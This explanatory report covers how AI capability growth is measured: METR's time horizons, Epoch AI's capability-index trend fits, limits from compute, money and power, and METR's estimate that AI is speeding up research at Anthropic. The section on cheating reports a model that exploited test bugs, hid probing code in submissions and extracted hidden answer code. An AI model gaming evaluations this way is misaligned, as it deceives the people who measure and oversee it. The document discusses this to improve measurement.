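To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. Once models could do most of these, only a few tasks were left to determine the length at which success fell to 50%.

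The confidence intervals grew accordingly. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, version 1.1 gave an estimate of 320 minutes, with an upper bound 2.3 times as high. For Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, the estimate was about 12 hours and the upper bound was 66 hours, more than five times as high. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the suite was nearly saturated and had far fewer very long tasks than short ones.

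Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from Anthropic, reached the limit in spring 2026. METR estimated an early version's horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval lies entirely within the one for Opus 4.6. Because most of the error is shared between models, METR might still have been able to tell which of the two was stronger, but not by how many hours. METR added Mythos to its graph on 8 May, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours.

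A task suite that is too easy can either hide or exaggerate progress. A much better model may complete only a few more tasks, but those few can add many hours to its estimated time horizon. For the models of early 2026, the graph supported little more than the claim that time horizons had passed a working day.

### The update of November 2026

METR published new measurements of public models on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) focus on abilities that could speed up AI research. They added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended tasks.

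The longest horizons are now about a working week and double roughly every 3.6 months, according to a report in The Information cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal names GPT-6 Astra among the models that have reached a week. This doubling time, equivalent to tenfold growth a year, is shorter than the 4.3 months that version 1.1 gave for models since 2023 but longer than the 2.9 months it gave for models since 2024, so it is not by itself evidence of a further speed-up.

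Progress in 2026 was faster than at least one informed forecast. In January, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Astra, released in September, had a horizon of roughly 40 hours, or one working week. The increase from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February implies a doubling about every four months, which is close to METR's trend. This is only a rough check, because the two estimates come from different sets of tasks and the Opus 4.6 estimate was very uncertain.

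The longer tasks reduce the ceiling problem, but METR estimated most of the human times in the new suite instead of measuring them.

### How long the long tasks really are

Estimated times were already common among the longest tasks in version 1.1, where testers had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more. For the others, METR relied on experts' estimates or on times recorded when it checked that a task worked. The reason is mostly practical, since one attempt at a 30-hour task takes up most of a skilled professional's working week and may fail. As a result, the part of the scale that the best models have now reached depends largely on judgments about how long the work would take.

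METR says that even its measured times probably overstate how long an expert would need, because its testers lack context. Correcting for that would shorten the horizons. Ignoring failed attempts, however, makes the measured times too short. If half of the testers give up on a task, the ones who finish are probably faster than average. ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account and found horizons 28% to 47% longer. Allowing for the uncertainty in human times also widened the confidence intervals by 14%.

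METR can fairly answer that such errors barely affect the growth rate, as ErnestScribbler's doubling times showed. This answer is weaker for the newest models, because misjudging only the very long tasks would change the growth rate.

The time a task takes a human is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for a model. In their reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rose with human time between 2 and 30 minutes. The step from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore easy, and a model that takes it quickly can seem to make a sudden leap. Outside that range, the relationship was close to the straight line METR assumes. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading time horizons alongside plots that show where human time predicts difficulty well.

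### When models cheat

Cheating became a serious problem for the measure in June 2026, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. With METR's standard scaffold, the model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model so far. METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test or using a strategy the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

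METR warned that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated runs in which the model cheated. No treatment is clearly right. Counting a cheating run as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Counting it as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which may be false. Leaving it out shrinks the sample, probably most on the hard tasks where models are more likely to cheat and METR already has little data.

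Success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, so small changes in scoring change the horizon a lot. On a curve like GPT-5's, if reviewers reject enough successes to lower the success rate at a given task length from 60% to 50%, the horizon shrinks by about 40%.

METR's manual reviews limit the effect of cheating on its results, and version 1.1 removed or revised some tasks that were easy to exploit. But reviewers can only correct the cheating they notice, and METR says the wording of its prompts can influence how often a model cheats. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve the summary before METR could publish it, which METR disclosed at the top.

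### Do the tasks match what AI companies train for?

A more basic objection is that time horizons may overstate progress on work that is hard to check. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), an analysis of METR's data, observes that every task in the original suite could be scored automatically. AI companies improve their models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. This works best when a computer can check the answer. If companies train models on tasks like those in the suite, horizons will grow faster than the ability to do work that is harder to check.

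Epoch AI offers some indirect support. It compared several measures of progress and found no acceleration on one of them, a version of WeirdML, the test of machine-learning programming, in which models had no external tools. Epoch suggests that this may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that setup. But Epoch had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

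To address part of the objection, Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or surroundings that change while the model works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar pace on both. Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a public test built from real software repairs. On that test, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models released in 2024.

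Neither check fully answers the criticism. Even the messier tasks had automatic scoring, and SWE-bench Verified by design includes only problems that a computer could check. The faster growth on SWE-bench could reflect training towards a popular test, although Kwa and colleagues suggest another explanation, that its time estimates are too low for the easier problems. METR's later work found similar exponential trends in other fields, at different levels. It also found that models' results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Naam's comparison with company data also found far shorter horizons in real work.

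### Tasks that need judgment

The November update addressed the objection more directly by including tasks with no answer key. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers, who design such evaluations themselves, scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

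However, models are improving at designing evaluations. METR rated the best results from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar", while newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can pass METR's bar and still not be one its researchers would use. Either way, models that could complete a week of programming work were at best marginal at a task METR's staff do in their jobs.

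The result matters for the claim that AI will soon automate AI research, because researchers have to choose which questions to pursue, often long before anyone can tell whether they chose well. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is joining the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on them. He thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work.

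METR can estimate how fast models are improving at programming, but not yet at judgment. It has only a few tasks that test judgment, and people have to grade them. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, told MIT Technology Review that tasks of this kind are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects their trends to remain difficult to establish.

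## Estimating the growth rate and testing whether it has risen

A growth rate on the ECI is the slope of a line through models' scores, plotted against their release dates. The usual way to find this line is least squares, which minimises the squared vertical distances between the line and the points. With t for a model's release date in years and y for its score, the slope is:

b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

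Here t̄ and ȳ are the average date and average score. Each of the following four models, from data that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026, set a record when it came out.

| Model | Release date | Years after o1-mini | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 0 | 136.6 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 0.59 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 1.25 | 155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 1.74 | 162.5 |

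The numerator is 25.2 and the denominator is 1.73, so the slope is about 14.5 points a year. o1-mini and Fable 5 contribute 22.5 of the 25.2 because they are furthest from the average date. The first and last models in a period therefore influence the estimated pace most.

The estimated growth rate is 14.2 points a year across Epoch's full list of 13 record-setting reasoning models, which are trained to work through intermediate steps before they answer. Leaving out the five models before GPT-5 raises the estimate to about 16.7.

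The estimated growth rate also depends on which models are included. Epoch and METR usually fit only models that set a record on release. Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153 in November 2025, counts under this rule, but Claude Opus 4.5, which came out six days later and scored 150, does not. Fitting every major release would show how fast the large developers' products improve, which can differ from how fast the best available model improves. Using only records also introduces a bias, because a model is more likely to set a record when measurement error raises its score.

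Even the list of records can change when Epoch refits the index. In the data behind Epoch AI's first analysis of the growth rate, GPT-5.2 scored 152.0, two points below Gemini 3 Pro. By September 2026, GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead. Opus 4.5 has since risen to 152, according to Epoch AI's results page for the model, *Claude Opus 4.5*.

A straight line can also give a plausible slope while fitting badly. A single line through all 18 records from GPT-4 to Fable 5 rises 13.6 points a year, nearly the same as the line for reasoning models alone. But it puts GPT-4 at 117, nine points below its actual score, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet four points too high. These errors suggest that the pace changed during the period.

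### The break of April 2024

Epoch AI first tested for such a change with 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 had set records. It fitted two straight segments that had to meet. Of the 5,000 dates it tried for the bend, 8 April 2024 gave the smallest squared errors. The record rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast.

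A bent line always fits past data at least as well as a straight one because it has more parameters. Epoch therefore compared the two using the AIC and BIC, which penalise extra parameters and are lower for better models. The bend lowered the AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. Epoch also resampled the records 2,000 times, and the bent line had the lower AIC in 90% of the samples and the lower BIC in about 80%.

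This is good evidence that progress sped up, but the exact date and size of the change are uncertain. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the interval for the size of the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times. Epoch also found a speed-up in METR's time horizons in 2024, but dated it to October and estimated it at only 40%.

Epoch AI notes that the ECI's units are arbitrary, so only relative changes in the slope are meaningful. But if a doubling of METR's time horizon corresponds to roughly 5 points, 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months. That matches METR's estimate for models since 2023, which is reassuring, but the two figures are not independent because Epoch derived the conversion from many of the same models.

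### One bend or two lines

Epoch AI later fitted two lines to the same history. The line for record-setting models without reasoning, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises 6 points a year. The line for record-setting reasoning models, from September 2024 onwards, rises 14 points a year.

The two descriptions nearly agree on the recent pace and differ mainly on how it began. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the non-reasoning line stood at 132.6 and the reasoning line at 137.3, a jump equal to almost nine months of progress at the old pace. A bent line cannot jump because its segments have to meet, so it can reach the later scores only by turning upwards before the reasoning models appear. Between 8 April and 12 September, a slope of 15.5 points a year gains about 4 points more than a slope of 6, which covers most of the 4.7-point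 jump.

The dating of one model probably also moved the estimated bend towards the spring. In the first analysis, Gemini 1.5 Pro appeared once, dated May 2024, with a score of 132.3. The later data list a May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7, so most of the apparently large gain in May came from the September update.

The two analyses give different estimates of the older pace, 8 and 6 points a year, largely because they start at different times. The first begins in December 2021, when the best model in the data scored 109, and includes the climb to GPT-4. The second begins with GPT-4, after which the top score barely rose for almost a year. Claude 3 Opus, released in February 2024, scored only 0.3 points more than GPT-4. The estimated speed-up therefore depends on whether the comparison includes the period before GPT-4.

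"April 2024" is therefore best read as the date at which a particular type of curve bends, rather than the date of an event. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models are easier to match to events, but someone has to classify the models. Epoch classified every model up to GPT-4.5 as non-reasoning, with seven named exceptions, and every later model as reasoning. Treating all later models as reasoning models does little harm, because only models that set records affect the lines.

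### Comparing eight curves

The first analysis compared a bent line only with a straight one, so it could not rule out that progress had sped up gradually. Epoch AI examined that possibility in April 2026 by fitting eight curves to each of four capability measures, with time t in years since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | Implied progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant pace |
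| Reasoning split | One line for each type of model | A jump and a new pace |
| Piecewise line | A line with one bend, or none if the BIC favours that | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Pace rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Pace rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Pace rises at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Pace grows by a constant percentage |
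| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at a finite date |

The four measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, the test of machine-learning programming. Epoch built both indexes with item response theory, the method behind the ECI, but applied it to individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. The mathematics index combines MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, a mock version of the AIME school competition, and results from MathArena. Epoch first adjusted the WeirdML scores because a model can get some answers right by guessing and cannot reach 100% on some questions.

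Epoch also prepared each dataset in four ways, and the main conclusions held in all of them. The first included only record-setting models, and the second included the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third used the best score available on each day, so a record that stood for 90 days counted 90 times. The fourth drew a straight line between successive records and took a value from it for each day, so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

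To rank the curves, Epoch tested how well they predicted scores they had not been fitted to, using expanding-window cross-validation:

1. Fit each curve to the early data only. For the ECI, this first window ended in June 2024.
2. Compare the curve's predictions with the later scores.
3. Add the next observation, refit every curve, and repeat.
4. Average the errors and rank the curves.

The error in each round is the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the forecast and the observed value. Epoch calculated it for the next observation and for all observations within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose the six-month error in advance as its main criterion, as a compromise between forecasting far enough ahead and having enough data.

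We can reproduce one round with the September 2026 scores. In this round, the data end on 7 October 2025 with GPT-5 Pro. The table compares two lines' predictions for the four records set in the next six months.

| Model | Actual ECI | Single line since GPT-4 | Reasoning models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 151.7 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 152.4 | 153.9 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 154.3 | 155.8 |
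| GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 155.3 | 156.8 |
| Root mean square error | | 2.4 | 1.1 |

The reasoning line does better, but it also falls behind by March 2026.

Over all the rounds, the reasoning split performed best on the ECI, the time horizon and mathematics. On these measures, reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On WeirdML, however, a single straight line fit best.

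The ranking is stronger evidence for the speed-up itself than for the shape of the curve. Epoch tested whether the ranking was stable by leaving out single observations, or a tenth of the data at a time in the daily versions, and checking whether another curve came out ahead. On each of the three measures, several other curves that rise faster than a straight line also did well, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate. Long forecasts are therefore uncertain, because a quadratic and an exponential can agree over six months and differ enormously over five years.

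Cross-validation also cannot remove all hindsight. Each round fits the curves without the later scores, but Epoch chose to separate reasoning models after it knew that they had pulled ahead. In June 2024, nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models, because none had been released.

### Where progress sped up

The term "reasoning" partly refers to a period. Epoch AI notes that, within the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, and models began to write out intermediate steps. The fits can date the speed-up to that period, but they cannot separate the effects of these changes.

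The measures on which progress sped up are heavily weighted towards mathematics and programming, two fields that developers had targeted and where a computer can check the answers. Models may not improve at the same pace on tasks such as drafting a legal strategy or managing a client.

WeirdML is also a programming test, so easy checking alone cannot explain the pattern. It bars models from using external tools and gives them only five attempts to submit working code. If these limits, and not just the shortage of early data, explain the steady pace, some of the gains elsewhere depend on models being able to use tools and try repeatedly.

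### What one record can show

Estimates of the current pace depend on which record scores are compared. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on 9 November 2026. GPT-5 scored 150 on 7 August 2025, so the record rose 24 points in 1.26 years, or about 19 points a year. Measured from o1, which scored about 143 on 17 December 2024, it rose 31 points in 1.9 years, or about 16 a year. Ending with Fable 5, which held the record in June 2026, gives even lower figures.

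| Starting model | Pace to Fable 5 (June 2026) | Pace to Fable 5.2 (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 15 points a year | 17 points a year |
| o1, December 2024 | 13 | 16 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 15 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 17 | 21 |

These figures range from 13 to 21, although they all describe the same index. A fitted line varies less because it uses every model in between. Adding Fable 5.2 to Epoch's 13 reasoning records raises the slope from 14.2 to about 15.6 points a year, much less than the increase from 15 to 19 in the row for GPT-5.

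Errors in the scores also matter more over short periods. Fable 5's 90% interval was about plus or minus 3 points. If Fable 5.2's is similar, the pace since GPT-5 could be from 17 to 21 points a year, and the choice of starting model adds further uncertainty.

Two months before this record, the same calculation would have suggested a slowdown. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April 2026, and at the start of September the best score in Epoch's data was still Fable 5's 162.5, a pace of about 2 points a year. Records come in steps, so the estimate tends to be too low just before a release and too high just after.

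A single high score can show that models reached a level of test performance by a certain date, which is enough to refute a forecast that they would stall below it. Showing that the pace has changed would take several more models above the old trend. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart and colleagues say that AI's contributions to AI research could speed up progress, but they call Fable 5.2's score "just one data point".

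Other evidence also suggests a recent speed-up at Anthropic, the developer of Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's ECI scores have also risen faster, by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and about 24 points a year from then to Fable 5.2. But Sonnet 4.5 was 3 points behind GPT-5 when it was released, so part of the later gain was catching up, and Anthropic's pace could double without the overall frontier's pace doubling.

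### How earlier trends have held up

The best way to test a trend is to extend it past the data and compare it with later results. The table shows this comparison for several earlier estimates. Each prediction continues a published pace or trend line, except Cotra's, which was a personal forecast.

| Estimate | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| ECI pace since April 2024 (15.5 points a year), extended from Gemini 3 Pro | 163 in June 2026 | 162 |
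| The same pace | 169 in November 2026 | 174 |
| ECI trend for reasoning models, data to 1 September 2026 | 165 to 166 in September 2026 | 166, later revised to 169 |
| The same trend | 168 in November 2026 | 174 |
| Seven-month doubling of time horizons, extended from o3's 110 minutes | 10 hours in September 2026 | About 40 hours |
| Cotra's forecast of January 2026 | 24 hours at the end of 2026 | About 40 hours by September |

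The ECI trends predicted scores well over about six months. At the pace from before April 2024, the June score would have been about 159, so the check supports the faster pace as well as continued progress. By November, both ECI predictions were 5 or 6 points too low.

Epoch AI published its trend with an interval that should contain the next record 90% of the time, which makes the November miss easier to judge. The interval allows for errors in the scores and for the usual scatter of records around the line. For Fable 5.2's release date, it ran from about 164 to 174, and the new record was at the very top. If the old trend had continued, a score at least that high would have had about a 5% chance.

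Even this overstates the surprise a little, because Epoch fitted the trend before it switched to Bayesian scoring, which moved scores by about a point. Epoch AI's page on Opus 4.5 now lists the best score on the index as 173, just inside the interval. Astra's first score, which Lee reported as 166, was almost exactly on the trend, and its revised score of 169 is about 3 points above it. The two newest records are therefore weak evidence of a faster pace, but neither rules out the old one.

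The seven-month doubling time for time horizons gave a much worse prediction, only a quarter of the observed value. METR's later estimate of 4.3 months would have given about 28 hours, closer but still too low. The tasks changed between the two measurements, and Kinniment and colleagues describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure", so the size of the error is uncertain. But a factor of four is hard to explain by the change in tasks alone.

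Scenario forecasts are harder to score because they include events as well as numbers. According to Mowshowitz, METR's estimate for Anthropic puts the speed-up of AI research several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. That scenario was among the more aggressive forecasts when it appeared, so this too suggests that forecasters have recently underestimated the pace of progress.

The misses do not justify adding a standard correction to every forecast. These estimates all cover the same period of faster growth, so they provide much less evidence than six independent tests would. Trends fitted before growth sped up gave forecasts that were too low, and those fitted during the speed-up will give forecasts that are too high once growth slows.

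Forecasts about jobs usually extend further ahead than any of these checks. Over two years, growth of 19 points a year instead of 14 adds 10 points, which is roughly a fourfold difference in the length of task a model can finish.

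## What drives the growth, and whether it can continue

Anyone who forecasts by extending a capability trend assumes that its causes will persist. Developers have improved language models by training them with more computation and finding better algorithms, and AI now helps with the research. Progress from any of these sources could speed up or reach a limit.

### Scaling laws and effective compute

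A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's errors to the amount of computation that went into training it. Researchers fit it to the results of many training runs. A common form is:

L = E + kC^(−α)

Here L is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. C is the number of calculations used in training, E is the loss that no amount of computation would remove, and k and α are constants estimated from the data. If α is 0.15, ten times as much computation removes about 30% of the loss above E, and the next tenfold increase removes about 30% of what is left. Steady progress therefore requires exponential growth in computation.

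Developers can use scaling laws to estimate roughly a larger model's loss, which measures how well it predicts text, but they may still not know whether it will be able to do a job task such as debugging a program. Each law also describes one way of training, so a better algorithm changes the law's constants.

Effective compute combines both causes of progress by multiplying training computation by the gain from better algorithms. If a developer uses four times as much computation as before, with an algorithm that needs only a third as much for the same result, its effective compute grows 12-fold. Researchers can estimate the computation used, but they usually have to infer the algorithmic gain from the improvement that computation does not explain, which may include the effect of better data.

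### How fast the inputs are growing

The computation used to train notable AI models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, which draws on Epoch AI's database. GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate, at about 9.4 × 10^26 calculations. About half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones. The seven models with the highest estimates come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google, although Anthropic's Fable 5.2 leads the ECI. Anthropic may train capable models with less computation, or outsiders may not know how much it uses.

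Extrapolating this long-run trend would not have predicted the speed-up of 2024, which Epoch AI links to reasoning models. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the tenfold yearly growth in task length, concludes that capability depends less on total computation than people had believed, because a new method can raise capability using a fraction of the training budget. The post also includes a guess that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but METR's measurements from November 2026 show no slowdown yet.

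The supply of chips limits how long training computation can keep growing. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Bogaart and colleagues report that it grew about sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and Epoch AI notes that this may just be a lull before sales of Nvidia's new Rubin chips appear in the data.

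Total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, faster than the quarterly additions, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. That average includes the surge of 2023. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, total capacity will eventually grow at that rate too. The largest training runs could still grow 4.3-fold a year for a while, but their share of the world's capacity would then double about every 15 months.

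Training compute still has room to grow. According to Epoch AI, the most powerful data centre in June 2025 had computing power equal to 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can do about 10^15 calculations a second. If training runs at 40% of that speed, the site could have done all of Astra's training in about three months. The computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a record site in late 2026 might do the same training in less than three weeks.

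Estimates of algorithmic progress are older and less certain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, found that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain a year. The 95% interval was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to yearly gains of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. The data ended in 2023, before reasoning models.

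The price of a fixed level of performance is falling much faster, by about 13-fold a year, Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026). Cheaper chips, smaller models and competition between sellers can all lower prices, so this figure does not measure algorithmic progress alone. It is most useful for predicting when firms will be able to afford what the best models can already do. If a task costs $100 today, the trend implies a price of about $8 in a year and 60 cents in two. The trend does not predict what the best model will be able to do by then.

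### Where chips, money and power could bind

Developers need chips to serve customers as well as to train models. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, even though supply is growing faster than computing power. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If demand still grows faster than supply, developers will have to raise prices, limit use, or take chips from training and research.

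Money may soon become a constraint. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending is tripling every year. If Anthropic's spending kept quadrupling every year, it would rise from an annual rate of about $40 billion to about $2.6 trillion in three years. Investors would fund that only if they expected enormous revenue.

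The companies that build most of the data centres are also running out of spare cash. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a projection from June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow, or sell shares to keep expanding.

AI already draws tens of gigawatts of power, comparable to New York state's usage, according to the same Epoch page. Newer chips do more work per watt, so power use grows more slowly than computing capacity. Still, four doublings from 30 gigawatts would reach 480, roughly the average electricity use of the United States.

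A shortage of any of these would probably slow progress rather than stop it. If growth in training computation fell from 4.3-fold to 2.5-fold a year while algorithms kept improving 2.8-fold, effective compute would grow 7-fold a year instead of 12-fold. If ECI points rise with the logarithm of effective compute, a pace of 14 points a year would drop to about 11. The drop could be larger, because researchers also need chips to test new algorithms.

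### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI could offset such a slowdown if it made researchers much more productive. METR tried to measure this effect at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks there and held about fifteen interviews. The team also studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the team did not ask to try the unreleased models.

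The main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR found that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses, such as those with different assumptions about how hard the tasks are, gave results from 1.1, which would mean almost no speed-up, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these analyses fit the data about equally well.

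The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says the earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which could make the 1.4 misleading. The 1.4 is the safer starting point for industry-wide forecasts because nobody has made a comparable assessment of the other developers.

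Results from unreleased models make a lasting speed-up more plausible. Mowshowitz points out that, from public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then rose at the old pace. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9, and a single jump explains the results less well. The estimate still depends on comparison with an earlier period when Anthropic's progress was relatively slow, and the benchmarks used are increasingly saturated.

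METR's overall estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up applies to well-specified tasks, and its team was not unanimous about it. Mowshowitz notes that the team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. The estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's employees disagreed with one another. One told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

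For now, the speed-up seems to come mostly from AI helping people do research. AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that this might change. METR thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, before AI became the main one, but it is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

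Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive.

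Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that a stronger case exists than the public one. That may be true, but METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret it. Publishing the evidence in full might therefore not settle the question.

The assessment also revealed a gap between Anthropic's public statements and its private views. In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had significantly boosted its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also thought the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

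Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

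### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than two, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The argument has three steps:

1. Training computation is growing no faster than before, so better algorithms must account for the whole speed-up. Algorithmic progress therefore has to more than double. Cotra estimates a factor of 2.5 to 3, and uses 2 to 3 because of the uncertainty about how much AI contributed.
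2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computation for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important, so the pace depends on the square root of labour. A pace two to three times as fast then requires four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, researchers need even more help to maintain it, so Cotra puts the current figure at perhaps ten.

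The factor of 3 assumes that computation and algorithms used to contribute equally to growth, measured in logarithms so that their contributions add up. If each contributed one unit a year and computation still does, algorithms must contribute three units for the total to double from two to four. With the trend figures above, 4.3-fold for computation and 2.8-fold for algorithms, the factor would be 3.4 and the labour requirement about 12-fold, so the older efficiency estimate makes Cotra's conclusion stronger.

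Different values for the other inputs can weaken the result considerably. The table shows the required increase in labour if computation and algorithms contributed equally in the past. Labour matters more than experiments in the column with a weight of 0.7, and less in the column with a weight of 0.3. None of the figures includes the adjustment in step 3.

| Assumed speed-up | Labour weight 0.7 | Labour weight 0.5 | Labour weight 0.3 |
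|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times, all due to AI | 2.3 times | 3.2 times | 7 times |
| 2 times, 80% due to AI | 3 times | 4.6 times | 13 times |
| 2 times, all due to AI | 4.8 times | 9 times | 39 times |

The middle row is METR's own judgment. With Cotra's equal weights, it implies that AI has made researchers four to five times as productive, before adjusting for ideas getting harder to find. That adjustment is probably small, because AI has been the main cause of the speed-up for less than a year. So if METR is right, a several-fold increase in labour seems well supported, but a tenfold increase requires more favourable assumptions.

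The first step also assumes that a point on the capability index always requires the same growth in effective compute. Davidson argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that some of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning. If so, the same research effort would produce more points, and the increase in labour could be smaller.

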